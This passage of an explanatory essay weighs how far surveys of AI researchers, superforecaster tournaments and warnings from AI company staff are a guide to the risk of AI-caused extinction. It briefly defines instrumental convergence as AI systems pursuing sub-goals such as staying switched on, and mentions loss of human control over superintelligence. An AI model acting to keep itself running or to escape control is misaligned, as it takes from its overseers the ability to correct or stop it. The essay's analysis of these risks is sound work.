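Many respondents complained about this statement. Some said that nuclear war was far too strong a comparison and that they would have agreed with something milder. Others objected that AI doesn't make decisions, because people choose how to train and use it. The word "plausible" is also ambiguous, since one person may apply it to a 1% chance and another only to a 20% chance. Respondents who agreed with the statement were not necessarily pessimistic about the field. Of all respondents, 87% expected research on language processing to have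 a good effect on the world overall, and 23% expected this and also considered a nuclear-scale catastrophe plausible.

Questions about policy are just as hard to compare. In 2023 AI Impacts asked respondents what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose a slower pace while 39% chose a faster one. In the survey that Sandle reported in November 2026, more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI. Opinion may well have changed in three years, but the questions differ too much to measure the change.

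### How 3%, 5% and 36% can all be true

The 3% and the 36% are shares of respondents, while the 5% is the median of the probability estimates they gave.

Imagine 100 researchers who answer all three questions without contradicting themselves. Fifty-eight of them put the chance of an extinction-level disaster at 5% or more, and most of those near the middle say exactly 5%, so the median is 5%. Of these 58, 36 think their figure is high enough to call a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war plausible, while the other 22 would call it plausible only if it were more likely. When asked for their biggest worry, three of the 100 say extinction, and the rest say misinformation, job losses or something else they think is much more likely or already happening.

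No survey has asked the same people all three questions, so the example shows only that the results are compatible. The groups actually surveyed also came from different fields and answered at different times. But the 2023 AI Impacts respondents gave a median estimate of 5% and also ranked false information as their top concern.

The 3% therefore doesn't show how likely researchers think a disaster is. O'Donovan and colleagues can fairly say that few researchers put existential risk first, but the survey's question doesn't support Karanam's conclusion that researchers aren't concerned about it.

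## Whether a survey median is a better guide than a few famous scientists

One reason to defer to a survey is that journalists look for strong views, so they are less likely to interview a researcher who puts the risk at 3% and isn't sure. Three laureates would be a tiny sample even if journalists didn't select this way, and because they disagree, a listener can pick whichever one suits them. A survey prevents this by counting every participant's answer equally. Grace and colleagues thank Yoshua Bengio by name for taking part in 2023, and his answer counted for no more than a doctoral student's.

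Eminent AI researchers also seem to be about as divided over the risk as other researchers. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 56.3% of respondents with more than 10,000 citations gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 57.8% of all respondents.

All this suggests that a survey describes what the field thinks better than a few famous scientists do. Whether its median is also a better guide to the truth depends on how independently respondents formed their views and whether they know anything relevant to the question.

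### Independence

The classic argument for trusting large groups is a theorem that the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published in 1785. If a group decides a yes-or-no question by majority vote, and every voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right and makes mistakes independently, the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter. Its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. For example, if each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right about 65% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98%.

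Most of that gain disappears if voters copy each other. If all 101 take their answer from one source, the majority is right 60% of the time, as often as the source is. If they form five camps of similar size, each following its own leader, the majority is right about 68% of the time even when the leaders are independent, which is barely better than three independent voters would do.

The extinction question asks for a percentage, so the theorem doesn't apply directly, but averages of numbers follow a similar rule. If the errors of any two respondents have a correlation of *ρ*, averaging *n* answers is only as good as averaging

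*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. In 2023, 1,321 people answered the basic version of the question. With a correlation of 0.2 they would be worth about five independent people, and three laureates with the same correlation would be worth about two. The survey would still win, but by much less than its size suggests. Nobody knows the real correlation, because measuring people's errors requires knowing the right answer.

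The philosopher Alvin Goldman's 2001 article *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* argues that a second expert's agreement adds weight only if that expert would have been less likely to agree had the first one been wrong. Followers who believe whatever their guru says would agree whether or not the guru was right, so their agreement gives an outsider no new evidence. Partial independence is enough. A researcher who first heard about extinction risk from Geoffrey Hinton, but then examined the argument and was willing to reject it, adds some evidence.

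AI researchers read the same papers and follow the same news, so some respondents to the 2023 survey may have been repeating Hinton and Bengio. The survey came a few months after two widely publicised open letters about AI, and both men had signed one that named extinction as a risk. But people answer a survey privately, while those who sign an open letter can often see who else has signed. The median for extremely bad outcomes was also 5% in 2016, years before ChatGPT or Hinton's warnings, so respondents are unlikely to have simply copied the two men. Many may still share the habit of saying 5% to mean "unlikely".

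### What researchers know about the risk

Condorcet's theorem also implies that when voters do worse than chance, adding more of them makes the majority less likely to be right. If each of 101 independent voters is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. A large survey of people who share a misconception is therefore a worse guide than asking one of them. AI researchers know how to build AI systems, but it isn't obvious how much that helps them judge whether those systems could end humanity.

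Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts how well they knew the ideas behind the warnings. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of AI systems with very different goals to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew the concept well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all, which is too low.)

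The respondents least familiar with AI safety research were also the least concerned. Of those who knew little about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 41% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 15% of those who knew the concept. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it. If so, the survey median is too low, because many respondents haven't encountered the main arguments.

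Only thin evidence suggests that researchers who know AI safety concepts are less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated. Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses, or about 10%. Roughly 9% of the respondents were safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship that funded the study. They know the terms and are already worried about the risk, so these few people could account for much of the pattern. Familiarity with instrumental convergence also had only a weak correlation (−0.23) with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, accounting for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

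Worry about AI could also lead people to read about it, rather than the other way round. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own data, where respondents who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9% on the extinction questions, compared with 5% for those who had thought little. A sceptic might add that knowing a theory's vocabulary doesn't make the theory true. Field had respondents read a short article, in most cases a warning about advanced technology, and found no significant change in their opinions. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but if ignorance were the main obstacle, one might expect some effect.

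Sceptics can also point to a knowledge gap. In Field's sample, people who knew more about Markov random fields, a specialised machine-learning tool, were somewhat more likely to think that AI able to outdo the best scientists is too far away to worry about. Each side can therefore say the other lacks the relevant expertise, and the survey can't show which expertise is relevant.

### Forecasting records

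Goldman thought track records might be a layperson's best evidence about whom to trust. Nobody has a track record on human extinction, but respondents to the AI Impacts surveys also predicted when AI would reach particular milestones, and some of the predicted dates have passed, so those forecasts can be checked.

The 2016 respondents did fairly well. Levermore (2023) judged that ten of 32 milestones had happened by February 2023, when the forecasts implied about nine. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, which is the average squared difference between the probability someone gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). A perfect score is 0, and 0.21 is only modestly better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% every time. But Levermore's method rounded probabilities down, which counted against the experts, and the score would have been worse if all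 their dates had been 1.5 times nearer or further away.

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, was impressed by the 2016 forecasts but dismayed by those of 2022. In 2016 the median respondent expected AI to write a good high-school history essay by 2023, which Alexander counts as exactly right. (Levermore, grading in February 2023, thought AI couldn't quite do this yet.) In 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, the median forecast for the same milestone was 2025. By Alexander's count, nine milestones arrived earlier than the 2022 respondents expected and none later. Several of the nine had been reached before the survey. For example, respondents expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although a program called Pluribus had beaten top professionals in 2019.

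Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a delay that sounds reasonable, such as five years for something of medium difficulty, regardless of the year in which they are asked. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical forecast date moved three years later, about half the six-year shift that would have occurred if everyone had repeated the same delay.

The 2023 respondents also underestimated progress in mathematics. Their combined forecast gave AI an even chance of being able to solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. Three years later, in September 2026, OpenAI published AI agents' solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*).

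People who underestimate the speed of AI don't necessarily underestimate its danger, since someone can expect rapid progress and still think humans will stay in control. But 42% of Field's respondents agreed that AI better than the best scientists is too far away to be worth worrying about. Anyone who gave a low estimate of the risk for that reason now has grounds to raise it.

Another response to the researchers' mixed record is to ask people who are good at forecasting. Ezra Karger and colleagues did this in a 2022 tournament that included "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting events such as elections. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months making forecasts and writing arguments meant to improve each other's accuracy. In the results Karger and colleagues published in 2023, the superforecasters'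 median estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% for the AI experts. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap.

If the superforecasters are right, the AI Impacts median is probably far too high, even allowing for the fact that it also covers disempowerment. But they earned their reputation on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and Levermore found no evidence either way on whether they are also good at long-range forecasts. The superforecasters also stopped updating their answers on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared.

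### Median or mean

Even someone who trusts the respondents has to choose how to combine their answers. Suppose five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%. The median is 5% and the mean is 17.2%. The median suits someone who wants to know what a typical researcher believes, and a few careless or extreme answers usually can't move it much.

The mean is more useful for deciding how much to spend on precautions. Someone who considers the five researchers equally likely to be right should give each answer a weight of one fifth, which produces the mean. The median would be the same if the 60% answer had been 6%, which makes it a poor basis for planning for a disaster. The choice would matter to someone who, like Hinton, would refuse to board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. The median answer to the basic extinction question in 2023 was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so that person would board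 if they relied on the median but not if they relied on the mean. Someone whose limit is 1% would refuse in both cases.

Neither the median nor the mean shows how much people disagree. Five researchers who all answered 5% would have the same median as the five in the example, and five who all answered 17.2% would have the same mean. In the 2023 survey, one in ten respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 25% chance, while 42% gave them less than a 5% chance. Field found two clusters of opinion, one that AI is a controllable tool and the other that it is an uncontrollable agent. A figure in the middle may therefore be one that few people in either cluster would defend.

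### Reasons and changes of mind

Unlike a survey median, an individual scientist's opinion usually comes with arguments that other people can challenge. Yann LeCun's comparison of AI with aircraft rests on the assumption that engineers will survive their failures and learn from them, which Hinton disputes. A layperson may not be able to decide who is right, but Goldman thought they could still learn something from whether one expert has answers to the other's objections, as long as they don't mistake debating skill for knowledge.

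Individuals can also explain why they have changed their minds. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, recalls that when Hinton left Google in 2023, he said he had once thought general AI was decades away but no longer did. This change is informative because it goes against his earlier belief. Paul Christiano, who estimated how far non-response might bias the surveys, has also publicly updated his view of the risk. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

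The 2023 respondents haven't had a chance to publicly revise their answers after three years of rapid progress. Their forecasts for high-level machine intelligence had already moved 13 years closer in the year before the survey, and they are now clearly out of date. The extinction median may be less outdated, since it didn't change when those forecasts did, but AI Impacts has published no newer figure to check it against.

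### Warnings from inside the companies

Staff at the leading AI companies can see things most survey respondents can't, including how their employers make decisions. Jacob Coxon, whose warning the BBC put to Hinton, had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

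Hubinger's second statement is more useful to an outsider than the first, because a senior employee is well placed to know whether the company has a plan. The 10% estimate is a judgement about the future, like the survey answers.

Critics called Hubinger's post "fear marketing", because it came weeks before a stock-market flotation that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. A company might benefit if investors believe its product is powerful enough to be dangerous. But saying that the company can't control what it is building could also frighten investors and invite regulation, so it is hard to say whether such a post would help or hurt Anthropic financially.

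Selection is a bigger problem. Anthropic has long presented itself as the more safety-minded company, which attracts people who worry about safety, and Hubinger leads a team that works on it. Employees who think the risk is negligible have little reason to reply to a colleague's resignation post. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The letter didn't collect probabilities, and a count of signatures doesn't show how many people declined to sign. The AI Impacts survey had non-respondents too, but its team has a list of everyone it invited.

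The staff warnings are not fully independent either. Two more Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported Coxon's account, but they were colleagues of Hubinger responding to the same post. Lichtenberg describes information cascades, in which people set aside their own judgement and copy a group because its agreement looks like strong evidence. The 100 million views of Coxon's post therefore don't make its claim more credible than earlier warnings that fewer people saw.

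A survey of company staff, with a list of invitees and private answers, would address some of these problems. It could also test Coxon's claim, reported by TechSpot, that senior employees are more worried. Among the published researchers in the 2023 survey, seniority made little difference.

### Why the exact figure may not matter

Katja Grace thinks it matters more that AI researchers don't rule out the danger than whether the 5% estimate is accurate. She would rather people respond to the estimates by urgently studying the risks in more detail than by acting on the exact numbers.

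Grace and colleagues also argue that the answers wouldn't vary so widely if there were strong evidence, understood by all experts, that an AI catastrophe was either certain or implausible. This argument requires much less of the respondents than the median does. They don't have to be good forecasters or know what instrumental convergence is, as long as they would recognise a convincing argument for safety if their field had one. It also doesn't require siding with the AI experts over the superforecasters. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, or about 1 in 260, and few people would board a plane with that chance of crashing.
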